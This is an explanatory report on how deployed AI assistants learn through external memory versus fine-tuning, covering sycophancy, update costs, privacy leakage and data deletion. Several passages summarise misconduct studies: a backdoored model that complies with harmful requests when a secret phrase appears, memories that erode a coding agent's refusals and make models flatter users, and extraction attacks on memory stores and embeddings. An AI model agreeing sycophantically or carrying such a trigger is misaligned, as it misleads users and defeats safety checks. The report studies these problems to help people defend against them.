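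Mem0's notes averaged only 47 tokens on the moral questions, so they did far more harm than the full conversation. Bensal and colleagues blame the step that extracts the notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. If a customer insists that the shop takes back worn shoes and the assistant explains that it does not, a note might keep only the customer's claim. Mem0's sycophancy rate fell only from 43.7% to 42.1% when the simulated assistant argued back, but it fell to 6.9% when the user then admitted the mistake. Saving the assistant's replies as well, or a summary of the whole conversation, reduced sycophancy.

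In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and asked models for personal advice, with and without a memory profile of the user. With the profile, agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. The difference between models suggests that training can reduce the effect.

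A user profile increases sycophancy mainly when it fits the user and is close to the question. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, while a profile of someone else changed little. Putting 32,000 tokens of other text between the profile and the question weakened the effect. A memory system that places the most relevant notes right beside the question therefore creates the conditions most likely to cause sycophancy.

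Some sycophancy comes from the weights. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that five models failed about 30% of its sycophancy tests on average with memory switched off, and far more with it on. Its judge could see the stored beliefs in both cases, which may have inflated the 30%.

Ignoring all of the user's history would defeat the purpose of keeping it, so *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell when to use a memory, limit it, update it or ignore it. For example, an agent should use a customer's shoe size when recommending shoes, but the customer's opinion of the return policy should not change how it describes the policy.

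### Openness helps and harms

The same trait may let a model learn from memory and make it vulnerable to bad memories. In tests by Bensal and colleagues, when the user had been right and the model wrong, a note of the user's view led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions.

Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* measures suggestibility, or how readily a model accepts reasoning from outside. Six models learned from stored critiques of their past answers. With the best version of the method, they scored an average of 8.1 percentage points higher than the same models without memory, and more suggestible models tended to gain more (rank correlation 0.402, p = 0.008). Megagon Labs warns that such models may also be easier to mislead.

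The correlation is modest, accounting for about 16% of the variation in the rankings. With only six models, the data points must also be model-task combinations, which are not fully independent. Still, an operator who chooses the model that learns best from its store may also be choosing one that needs closer checks on what goes into that store.

### Finding the change and undoing it

Fine-tuning produces one new set of weights, so an operator can rerun the safety tests once before deployment. The tests can miss misconduct that appears only in special circumstances. Qi and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

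Memory changes with every record, and each customer may have a separate store, so a test before launch covers only the first day. Checking often enough is expensive. In the customer-service simulation, Shao and colleagues ran ten test requests after every ten rounds. If an agent misbehaves on 5% of requests, the chance that it passes all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If a change in the model's conduct shows up in 5% of conversations, it takes 59 tests to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. For a shop with 10,000 customers, each with a separate memory, one round of checks would take 590,000 test conversations. A more practical check is to run a sample of real requests with the memory on and off and look closely at the answers that differ. The operator of a fine-tuned model can do much the same by keeping the old weights for comparison.

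Going back to the old weights or an empty memory undoes the change but loses everything the system has learned. Repairing the new weights would keep what was useful, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Guo, Chen and colleagues restored refusals with ten safety examples. But when Shao and colleagues gave extra safety training to a model that had trained itself on coding problems, its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level.

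With an external memory store, an operator can delete a harmful record if provenance and version data make it traceable, as with the refund that brought a high rating. That doesn't work when the damage comes from many individually harmless records, as it may have with the coding agent. Shao and colleagues tried telling that agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

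## What each kind of update costs

The cost of fine-tuning a shop's assistant includes collecting or writing the training examples (about 500 per stage in the July 2026 comparison of eight methods), computing time for the training, and rerunning the safety tests before customers use the new weights. If those weights cannot run on servers shared with the provider's other customers, every answer may also cost more from then on.

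External memory shifts most of the cost from updating to answering questions. Writing a record takes a few model calls, and consolidating the store takes more. But the model then rereads the records for every question that uses them, and the customer waits while the system searches. So whether external memory is cheaper than fine-tuning depends mainly on how many questions arrive between updates.

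### Sharing one set of weights

A server loads a model's weights into GPU memory once and uses them for every request, so it can batch requests from different shops and serve some shops while others are quiet. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB at the usual two bytes per weight. A shop with its own fully fine-tuned copy needs that much GPU memory all day, even when nobody is asking questions.

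Adapters narrow the gap because everyone shares the large tables. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter adds two 4,096-by-16 tables, about 131,000 numbers in total, or 0.8% as many. Celik and colleagues used 12.15 GB of graphics memory to train with either two or eight adapters, because only one adapter was loaded at a time and the rest stayed in the computer's ordinary memory.

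That design loses some of the benefit of batching because requests that need different adapters cannot run together. Celik and colleagues put the router's computation at less than 0.1% of that needed to answer a question, but this assumes that the adapter is chosen once for a whole task. A help desk would have to choose an adapter for every question, so the base model would read each question twice, once to route it and once to answer it.

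### Which models customers can still train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027.

Even customers who can fine-tune OpenAI's models have few to choose from. In November 2026, OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, included training only for the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and for none of the GPT-6 models. In August, OpenAI still listed training for o4-mini at $100 an hour, but the fine-tuned version of that model was due to shut down on October 23.

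The table of Claude models in Anthropic's *Pricing* lists prices for input, output and caching, but not for training. Amazon and Google set their own prices for the Claude models they sell. Anyone can train a model with downloadable weights, as Engram did with Qwen 3.8 27B. For many customers, the choice is therefore between a strong closed model with a memory and an open model they can fine-tune.

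A fine-tuned model also lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on October 23, 2026, and recommended GPT-5.4 nano as the replacement, which is not on the list of models that customers can train. A business using one of those fine-tuned versions loses what it paid for training. If it had kept the information in a text store instead, it could copy the store to the new model, though it would have to check how that model handles the old notes. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and each retirement requires another round of training and testing for the fine-tuned system.

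### Finding the break-even point

Suppose the two routes would answer customers equally well, so that only cost matters. Over some period, let

- N be the number of questions and U the number of updates
- W be the cost of writing one update into memory, including consolidation
- m be the extra tokens the model reads per question, at a price of p per token
- T be the cost of data and training for one fine-tuning update, and V the cost of testing it
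- s be the extra cost of serving the fine-tuned model, per question

The memory costs UW + Nmp, and fine-tuning costs U(T + V) + Ns. Setting one below the other and collecting the terms, memory is cheaper when

N(mp − s) < U(T + V − W)

Suppose a shop changes its rules four times a year. Each update costs $500 to train and test with fine-tuning, or $5 to write to memory, so updates by fine-tuning cost 4 × $495 = $1,980 more per year. Memory adds 2,000 tokens to each question, which costs $0.002 at $1 per million tokens, while the fine-tuned model costs nothing extra to serve. The two methods therefore cost the same at 990,000 questions a year, and memory is cheaper below that.

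With prompt caching, providers charge much less for text that the model has recently processed. If reused context costs a tenth as much, the threshold rises to 9.9 million questions. The discount helps with a playbook, because the same text opens every prompt, but does little for a store that fetches different records for each question.

Memory is cheaper at any volume if s is larger than mp and writing costs less than training and testing. Fine-tuning is cheaper at any volume if W is larger than T + V and s is small.

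A private copy of the model adds a fixed cost, because a server costs the same however few questions it answers. If the private copy costs $2 an hour more than buying the same answers from a shared model, the extra cost is $17,520 a year. Adding this to the $1,980 on the right-hand side raises the threshold from 990,000 questions to 9.75 million.

### The same sum with current prices

GPT-4.1 mini is one of the few models that a provider sells in both ordinary and fine-tuned versions, at least to existing customers. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* lists the ordinary prices per million tokens as $0.40 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $1.60 for output. The fine-tuned version costs twice as much for all three.

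For a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 300, the surcharge s is therefore $0.00088. Reading 2,000 tokens of memory costs $0.0008, so memory is cheaper at every volume. The surcharge doubles the price of the question and answer, so fine-tuning can be cheaper only if reading the memory costs more than the question and answer together. Here that means more than 2,200 tokens of memory, or 8,800 if the memory is cached. For a 20,000-token playbook, with the other figures as before, fine-tuning would become cheaper after about 280,000 questions without caching and 1.8 million with it.

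At $5 per million training tokens, three passes over 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each cost a total of $7.50, so almost all of the $500 in the example would go on preparing data and testing.

But searching can cost more than reading the results. OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its hosted file search, or $0.0025 per question, which is three times the price of reading the 2,000 tokens it returns. With that fee, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini becomes cheaper after about 820,000 questions. An operator can avoid the fee by running its own search.

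For newer models, the table gives the number of questions after which reading a 2,000-token memory has cost a total of $1,980 at November 2026 prices. The calculation assumes that a fine-tuned version would cost no more to run. Customers can't train the OpenAI models listed, so for those models the last two columns show only how quickly the cost of reading the memory increases.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | Break-even, uncached | Break-even, cached |
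|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | 99,000 | 990,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 124,000 | 4.95 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | 495,000 | 9.9 million |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1.00 | $0.05 | 990,000 | 19.8 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 9.9 million | 99 million |

The cached column flatters a quiet shop. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to put text in the cache for five minutes, and on Claude Sonnet 5.5 a later read costs 0.05 times the normal price. If k questions share one write, the average price per token, as a multiple of the normal one, is

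(1.25 + 0.05(k − 1)) / k

The average price of the cached text per question is 0.062 times the normal price with 100 questions per write, 0.17 times with ten, and 1.25 times with one. A shop that gets a question every ten minutes would have to write this cache each time, so it would pay more than without it. A one-hour cache, which costs twice the normal price to write, would lower the shop's average to about 0.38.

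A growing memory can also make Claude Haiku 5.5 much more expensive. Once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, including cached text, Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole prompt. Without caching, a prompt of 99,000 tokens costs about one cent and a prompt of 101,000 tokens about five.

Anthropic gives a 50% discount on jobs that can wait, such as overnight consolidation. At that rate, having Claude Sonnet 5.5 read and rewrite a 2,000-token store costs about 1.2 cents. Doing this for 10,000 customers, each with a separate store, costs $120 a night, so it makes sense to skip the stores that haven't changed.

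Testing those stores costs more. Checking every customer's memory once would take 590,000 test conversations. At GPT-6.1 Terra's prices, with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per conversation, this would cost about $2,650, more than five times what the example allows for training and testing a new set of weights. For an operator that tests this thoroughly, W is much larger than $5.

### What a growing memory costs to build and read

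Placing the whole memory in every prompt gets expensive as the memory grows. If each ticket adds 50 tokens to a playbook, the playbook is 50,000 tokens long after 1,000 tickets. A model that reads the whole playbook for every ticket will have read about 25 million tokens of memory in total, and doubling the number of tickets would roughly quadruple that total. If a search returned at most 2,500 tokens per ticket, the model would read at most 2.5 million tokens of memory over the same 1,000 tickets.

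*Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis, 2026) measured the difference. Its method, GraphMemory, keeps the short lessons that ACE would put in its playbook but links related lessons in a graph. For each question, a model reads an index of short keys and picks up to six lessons to start from. Ordinary code then follows the links that have helped most often, and stops after 12 lessons or 2,500 tokens. The paper compared GraphMemory with ACE on two financial tasks, labelling terms in reports (FINER) and calculating with formulas (FORMULA). Each cell gives ACE first and GraphMemory second.

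| Task and model | Tokens to build the memory | Estimated cost to build | Tokens to run the test | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 131M / 20M | $157 / $24 | 18M / 1.4M | 85% / 81% |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 42M / 8M | $26 / $5 | 4M / 0.6M | 83% / 84% |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 327M / 57M | $392 / $68 | 42M / 9M | 78% / 75% |

GraphMemory used 81% to 85% fewer tokens than ACE to build its memory and 79% to 92% fewer to use it. With Claude, ACE was a few points more accurate. On FORMULA the gap was eight of 200 questions, which could be due to chance because each setting was run only once. There is no comparison on FINER with Qwen because ACE's playbook grew too large for the GPU's 48 GB of memory.

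The dollar savings are probably overstated, because Farhat and colleagues priced everything without caching, and a playbook gains more from caching than a search does. On the FORMULA test with Claude, ACE used about 90,000 tokens per question, roughly 13 times as many as GraphMemory's 7,000. If 80,000 of ACE's tokens were cached playbook, at a tenth of the price, ACE would cost less than three times as much as GraphMemory. Caching helps less while the playbook is still growing, because a provider can reuse the processed text only up to the first change.

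GraphMemory also took about 1.8 times as long to answer each question (4.7 seconds against 2.6 on FORMULA), because it makes an extra call to the model to choose the lessons. Farhat and colleagues suggest that choosing them by embedding search would be faster.

These experiments also show that W can be large. ACE spent 31 to 39 cents per training example with Claude, and GraphMemory 5 to 7 cents. Changing 60 days to 30 in a single record costs almost nothing, but learning from 1,000 examples cost ACE $392, almost as much as the worked example's allowance for training and testing together. Engram similarly reports that training costs 5% to 30% as much as building its notes.

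For an agent that uses many tools, memory may be a small part of the cost. Zhou and colleagues counted the tokens used on a sample of GAIA tasks by Memento, an agent that retrieves past cases to plan its research. Memento used 26,000 input tokens and 4,700 output tokens per task at the easiest level, 48,000 and 6,900 at the middle level, and 121,000 and 9,800 at the hardest. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's current prices, that is about 10, 17 and 34 cents a task.

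Most of the input came from tool results, such as web pages. Zhou and colleagues did not measure the share that came from memory, but 2,000 tokens of memory would be 8% of the input on the easiest tasks and under 2% on the hardest. A memory could save money overall if it spared the agent from reading one long web page. Retrieving too many cases still wastes money, because 32 cases take about eight times as many tokens to read as four, and they gave slightly worse answers. Researchers who built case-based systems in the 1990s called this the swamping problem, in which the work of searching a growing store outweighs the benefit of what it holds.

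### What it costs to train without forgetting

Fine-tuning costs more if the operator wants to keep the model's earlier skills. Celik and colleagues used their method, CaLLM, which routes each task to an adapter, to adapt a Gemma model with 12 billion weights to eight tasks in turn on a single graphics processor. The tasks ranged from answering science questions to completing Python code.

| Method | Hours | Peak graphics memory (GB) | Final average score (0 to 1) |
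|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | none | 0.29 |
| Plain fine-tuning of one adapter | 68.2 | 12.15 | 0.16 |
| EWC penalty | 76.9 | 12.48 | 0.26 |
| Replay of old examples | 125.8 | 12.10 | 0.15 |
| O-LoRA | 75.1 | 25.20 | 0.15 |
| CaLLM, up to eight adapters | 59.5 | 12.15 | 0.41 |

Replay took almost twice as long as plain fine-tuning, and O-LoRA needed twice the memory to keep its tasks apart. Of the methods in the table, only CaLLM did better than the unmodified model, so an operator could have paid for 126 hours of computing and ended up with a worse assistant. TreeLoRA, which groups adapters by how similar the tasks' gradients are, also did better than the unmodified model, with a score of 0.39, but Celik and colleagues give no hours or memory figures for it.

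CaLLM takes as many training steps as plain fine-tuning on the same data, so its training compute is the same. Celik and colleagues report 7,339 trillion operations for each and estimate that routing adds 0.5%. That total must be far too low, because by the estimate they use for the router, it would cover only a single reading of about 306,000 tokens, while the training made three passes over 40,000 examples. Correcting the total would leave the two methods equal and make routing's share even smaller. The other methods' training programs didn't record operations, so they can be compared only by hours and memory.

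Testing took longer than training in a second experiment, where data arrived in 500 chunks of 40 examples and CaLLM was tested on each chunk before being trained on it. Testing took 72.3% of the 19.3 hours, or about 100 seconds per chunk, and training took 18.4%, or about 26 seconds per chunk. The tests covered only the new examples, so safety tests and checks on older tasks would raise V further.

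Updating memory is clearly faster than fine-tuning when a person or an agent can simply write the change down, but it may be slower when the system has to learn from examples. GraphMemory took 46 to 68 seconds to learn from each example, longer than CaLLM spent training on 40 examples, though the tasks and models were different.

### Volume, change and size

With the illustrative figures ($495 saved per update, $1 per million tokens, no serving surcharge and no caching), memory is cheaper up to these numbers of questions a year:

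| Extra tokens per question | 1 update a year | 4 updates | 52 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 990,000 | 3.96 million | 51.5 million |
| 2,000 | 247,500 | 990,000 | 12.9 million |
| 20,000 | 24,750 | 99,000 | 1.29 million |

The number of questions above which fine-tuning is cheaper than external memory rises in proportion to the number of updates and falls in proportion to the amount of text the model reads per question. The size of the memory store has little effect if a search keeps that text short. For a shop that changes a rule every week and retrieves a few hundred tokens per question, fine-tuning would almost never be cheaper.

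Fine-tuning makes most sense for a long text that is needed for every question and rarely changes, such as 20,000 tokens of examples of how a company phrases its replies. If the examples change once a year, training becomes cheaper than having the model read them each time after about 25,000 questions, or 495,000 if a cache cuts the price of reading them to a twentieth.

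## Who can read the stored data and whether it can be deleted

Suppose a customer returning a pair of shoes tells the shop's assistant that diabetes has made their feet swell. The shop now holds health data, and the customer may want to know who else could read it and whether the shop could delete it on request. A system can be good at restricting access and bad at deletion, or the reverse. For example, a sealed archive protects a secret from readers but may make it harder to destroy.

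External memory's main advantage over fine-tuning is that stored data is easier to delete. It compares less favourably on who can read the data, because the store holds the customer's exact words and the system deliberately fetches them into the context.

### What a fine-tuned model gives away

A model memorises a training example when it keeps information about that example in particular, beyond what the other examples would have taught it. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a counterfactual definition, which compares models trained with an example x and without it:

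mem(x) = E[M(f, x) | x in the training data] − E[M(f, x) | x not in the training data]

Here f is a trained model, and M measures how well f does on x, such as the probability it gives to a missing word. Suppose models trained on the customer's message fill in the reason for the return as "diabetes" 60% of the time, and models trained on everything except that message do so 2% of the time. The memorisation is then 58 percentage points.

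Extraction means recovering a training example from the model. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) counts a name as extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of the text that preceded it in the training data. Membership inference means determining only whether an example was in the training data. That alone can do harm, since knowing that someone's file helped train a diabetes clinic's model reveals their diagnosis. Researchers often report the success of membership inference as an AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training example higher than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

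Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measure memorisation by splitting the data in half and training one model on each half. For each token they compute

log p(token; model) − log p(token; reference)

where the reference is the model trained on the other half. Whatever both halves teach cancels out. If the model gives each digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.1, the difference is 2.2 per digit. Over eight digits, the model makes the true number 43 million times more likely than the reference does.

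In one study, researchers fine-tuned models on student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases. Memorisation grew with longer training, higher learning rates and smaller datasets. Stopping training when the loss on unseen examples was lowest prevented much of it, but helped least with rare details. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples included a question about an applicant's favourite number, and the answer was four random digits that appeared nowhere in the text. The model memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly while its overall loss looked healthy. A shop that monitored only the overall loss could fail to notice that its model had memorised a customer's phone number.

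The proposed remedy penalises any token whose advantage over the reference passes a threshold. It brought the 20 numbers close to the level of an untrained model with almost no increase in loss. But the deployed model learns from only half the data, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Names in hospital reports were harder to extract. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 private German discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the inputs but never in the plans. The table shows how many names each model completed correctly when given the preceding text and the first letter, with the number of different names in brackets.

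| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The reports were private, so the names that models completed correctly before fine-tuning were presumably lucky guesses at common names. Fine-tuning raised the number of correct completions in the three smaller models and lowered it in the two larger ones. The number of different names changed less, and either in the same direction or not at all. Szep and colleagues treat this simple test as an approximate lower bound on what an attacker could extract. How often a name occurred in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models produced it.

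*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that how much text a model repeats word for word does not necessarily predict what people can learn by questioning it. A model that never reproduces the customer's message might still answer "diabetes" when someone asks why the customer returned the shoes.

Fine-tuning can also make a model reveal data from earlier training. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how ChatGPT, after fine-tuning through its public interface, produced pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorised earlier. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied email addresses that small models had learned and then largely stopped giving after other training. Further fine-tuning on data that contained no real addresses raised the recovery rate by 6 to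 21 percentage points across six models.

Email addresses can be partly guessed from names, so Li and colleagues compared a model that had once seen the addresses with a matched model that had not. The same adapters raised recovery from 42% to 63% in the first model but did not raise it in the second. The old data was still affecting the weights after direct questions had largely stopped revealing it. The effect was much weaker for random pairings.

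### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one example can affect the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one example, and let A be a training method that involves some randomness. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

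A small ε means the method would produce almost the same models with or without the customer's message. δ allows for rare cases where the limit set by ε fails, and should be well below one divided by the number of examples.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an attacker starts out 50% sure that the message was in the training data, seeing the model can raise that to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This limit is 62% for ε = 0.5, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.97% for ε = 8. Szep and colleagues used values from 2 to 8 with δ = 0.00001, so the upper end of their range guarantees very little, although the actual protection can be much stronger.

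The differential privacy limit, ε, usually covers one example, but a customer may have sent many. For ten messages from one person, ε is ten times as large. A shop that wants to protect each customer rather than each message has to group the data by customer before training.

The usual way to achieve the guarantee in fine-tuning is to cap the length of each example's gradient and add random noise to the total at each step. This limits what the model can learn from any one customer, but also from patterns that only a few customers share. On the discharge summaries, this method cut one measure of leaked names by over 60%, the largest drop of any method tested. However, training was unstable, often needed larger batches and more time, and gave results that varied from run to run. Szep and colleagues found that unlearning or preference training after fine-tuning gave a steadier balance of privacy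 and performance. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced memorisation to the level of an untrained model only by losing most of the gains from fine-tuning.

### Who can read a store

The basic protection for an external memory is per-user access control. Each record is labeled with the customer it belongs to, and the system searches only the records of the customer who is logged in. Ordinary code has to apply this filter before the search. Instructing the model to keep other customers' details secret is much weaker, because those details would already be in its context.

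In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested retrieval systems without such a filter. They built the systems over 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, then tried to extract the contents by asking questions. With GPT-3.5, 250 questions yielded 122 different word-for-word excerpts from the emails and 106 from the medical conversations. Summarising the retrieved text before passing it to the model roughly halved this kind of leak, but did little when the questions targeted specific private details.

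One study also found that retrieval can reduce leakage from the weights. The experiments used GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights whose training data included the Enron emails. The table shows how much of the training data the model output when other text was in the context.

| Text added to the context | Training emails reconstructed, from 1,000 prompts | Email addresses from training, from 5,000 prompts |
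|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 245 |
| Random noise | 211 | 62 |
| Medical conversations | 34 | 2 |
| Wikipedia text | 70 | 2 |
| Emails from a web-standards group | 33 | 4 |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on the retrieved text and less on what it had memorised. With the web-standards emails, however, the model gave out 20 email addresses and 65 phone numbers from the store itself. The protection also disappears if an attacker can use the model without retrieval.

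Agents can leak stored requests in a similar way. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025), Wang and colleagues gave two agents a memory of 200 past requests each. With 30 questions, they recovered 50 of the requests from an agent that looked up health records and 26 from one that shopped online. All of an agent's users shared one memory. The health agent leaked 50 requests when it searched its memory by spelling and 20 when it searched by meaning.

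Per-user filters would have stopped most of this, since attackers would have found only their own requests. However, *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes attacks that get past these filters through a malicious tool connected to the agent. The tool runs while the victim is logged in, so the filter correctly lets the victim's records through. A shop that connects its assistant to outside services therefore has to control what those services can receive as well as who can log in.

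Some leaks come from records the system saved without being asked. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real use, which found that the system had created 96% of them without a request from the user. Customers can't judge the risk of records they don't know about. They also report that about thirty ordinary questions can be enough to tell whether a particular document is in a store. This is membership inference again, but without any training.

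*DP-MemView* (2026) uses differential privacy to limit how much a protected attribute in an agent's memory can influence the agent's outputs over repeated use. The limit applies to all the outputs together, because many answers can reveal a fact that one answer barely hints at.

The search index needs protection too, because its embeddings can sometimes be turned back into text. An operator might overlook this and encrypt only the stored text, since embeddings look like meaningless numbers. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) used embeddings from a model that OpenAI sells to recover the exact wording of 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, roughly the length of the customer's remark about diabetes, and longer ones would probably be harder to recover exactly.

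According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), every published attack needs either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Access is easy to get when the model is a commercial service. The vectors should therefore have the same protection as the text.

### Removing a record and unlearning an example

Deleting a text record is an ordinary file operation. Removing an example from trained weights is much harder, because each training step builds on the ones before it. The clean solution is to retrain from a point before the model saw the example. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the compute this takes by splitting the data into shards and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. With ten equal shards, retraining takes about a tenth of the compute, but each model learns from less data.

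Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Early methods fell short on two benchmarks from 2024. In one of them, *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then tried to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. None of the methods they tested matched a model trained only on the remaining authors closely enough to count as effective.

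Shi, Lee and colleagues, in *MUSE*, tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using six criteria. Most methods at least partly stopped a model from repeating the text or answering questions about it. Only one avoided severe leakage on a test of whether a text had been in the training data, and the methods worked poorly for large removals or successive requests. Changing the weights too much can also reveal a deletion, because unusually poor performance on one customer's message shows that the message was removed.

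Some "unlearned" content also returns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), rounded the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits each, which operators often do to save memory. Models unlearned with methods designed to protect their general abilities showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change. Deeb and Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts, which the models could not have worked out from the first group.

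The 2026 evidence for unlearning is somewhat better. Li and colleagues were much less able to recover email addresses after applying negative preference optimisation, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers. They also cite methods designed to withstand later fine-tuning, but note that audits can still find traces of information that a model no longer gives out directly. Unlearning can therefore make a model less likely to reveal a customer's data, but only retraining a large language model without the data makes certain that it is gone.

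### One erasure request, followed through every copy

Suppose the customer with diabetes asks the shop to delete their health information. That information came from one line in a chat, but it may now exist in several forms.

When the shop deletes the line from the conversation log, many databases keep the deleted row in the file until something overwrites it. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 35 secrets in an agent's conversations, deleted them in the ordinary way, and found all 35 still in the raw database files. They also found that one version of Mem0 copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table.

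The assistant may have saved a summary of the customer's message, such as "customer has diabetes, needs a wide fit". *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when only the original message was deleted, a secret could still be recovered from the summary about 20% of the time. Rewriting the summary, deleting it or blanking out the secret all reduced this to zero in the paper's tests.

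The 20% figure is probably too low for this customer. Chen and colleagues used random codes, which a summary tends to drop. Ameur and colleagues planted door codes and similar details that looked worth remembering, and a model with 7 billion weights copied 60 of 71 of them into its notes word for word. A medical reason for a return also looks worth remembering, so a model is probably more likely to keep it than a random code.

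The embedding, which is the vector made from the message, needs deleting too. Many vector databases only mark a vector as deleted and leave it in the file, because removing it would mean rebuilding part of the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that people with access to the file can still reconstruct the content.

Consolidation may have merged a customer's message with others into a lesson such as "customers with swollen feet usually want an exchange, not a refund". Nothing in the lesson points back to that customer unless the system recorded its sources. Such provenance records help trace the lesson, but they can also obstruct deletion. Ding and colleagues note that data in a history designed to be unalterable cannot be erased without violating that design. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes deletion from forgetting, where the system keeps a memory but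 rarely retrieves it, so a version that the search skips is still stored.

A provider's prompt cache may hold the processed text of the note, but Anthropic's caches expire after at most an hour without use, so this copy is usually gone before anyone acts on the deletion request. An operator's own cache of finished answers can last much longer.

Data deleted from the live store remains in earlier backups. Rewriting old backups for each deletion request is impractical, so operators usually let them expire on a schedule and keep a list of deletions to repeat if they restore one. A faster way is to encrypt each customer's data with its own key and store the keys separately from the backups. Destroying one key then makes that customer's records unreadable in every backup at once. *Ghost Vectors* proposes this for embeddings.

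If the shop trains a shared adapter on its conversations each month, the message has also affected the adapter's weights, and deleting the training file doesn't change them. The shop can retrain the adapter without the message if each month's adapter starts from the original model. If each one starts from the previous month's adapter instead, the message influences every later version, and the shop has to go back to the last adapter trained before the message arrived and retrain from there.

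Separate keys solve the backup problem but don't reach the notes and lessons that a model wrote from the message, since those have keys of their own. Ameur and colleagues fixed this by making the keys depend on each other. In their system, Linera, the key for a note is a scrambled combination of the keys for everything the model read when writing it:

k_note = H(k₁, k₂, …, k_m, r)

H is a one-way function and r is a secret belonging to the note. After the system destroys k₁, nobody can compute k_note, so every copy of the note becomes unreadable, along with anything written from it, and the system doesn't have to find any of them.

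In one test, an attacker had every file and all the current keys. Ordinary deletion left 70 of 71 forgotten secrets recoverable, and destroying each record's separate key left 67. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

The cost is that Linera also destroys notes that merely had the message in view. If a note depends on f messages and customers delete a random share p of all messages, the chance of losing the note is

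1 − (1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, a note written from 4 messages has about a 4% chance of being lost, and one written from 100 messages has a 63% chance. The table shows results from two long conversations, with a small model writing the notes. The answer score is the F1 score on 60 questions whose evidence was not deleted.

| What the model read before writing notes | Average messages behind a note | Notes lost when 1% of messages go | Answer score, before and after | Secrets left by separate keys (of 11) |
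|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions and earlier notes | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 / 10.5 | 7 |
| 16 messages | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 / 16.4 | 6 |
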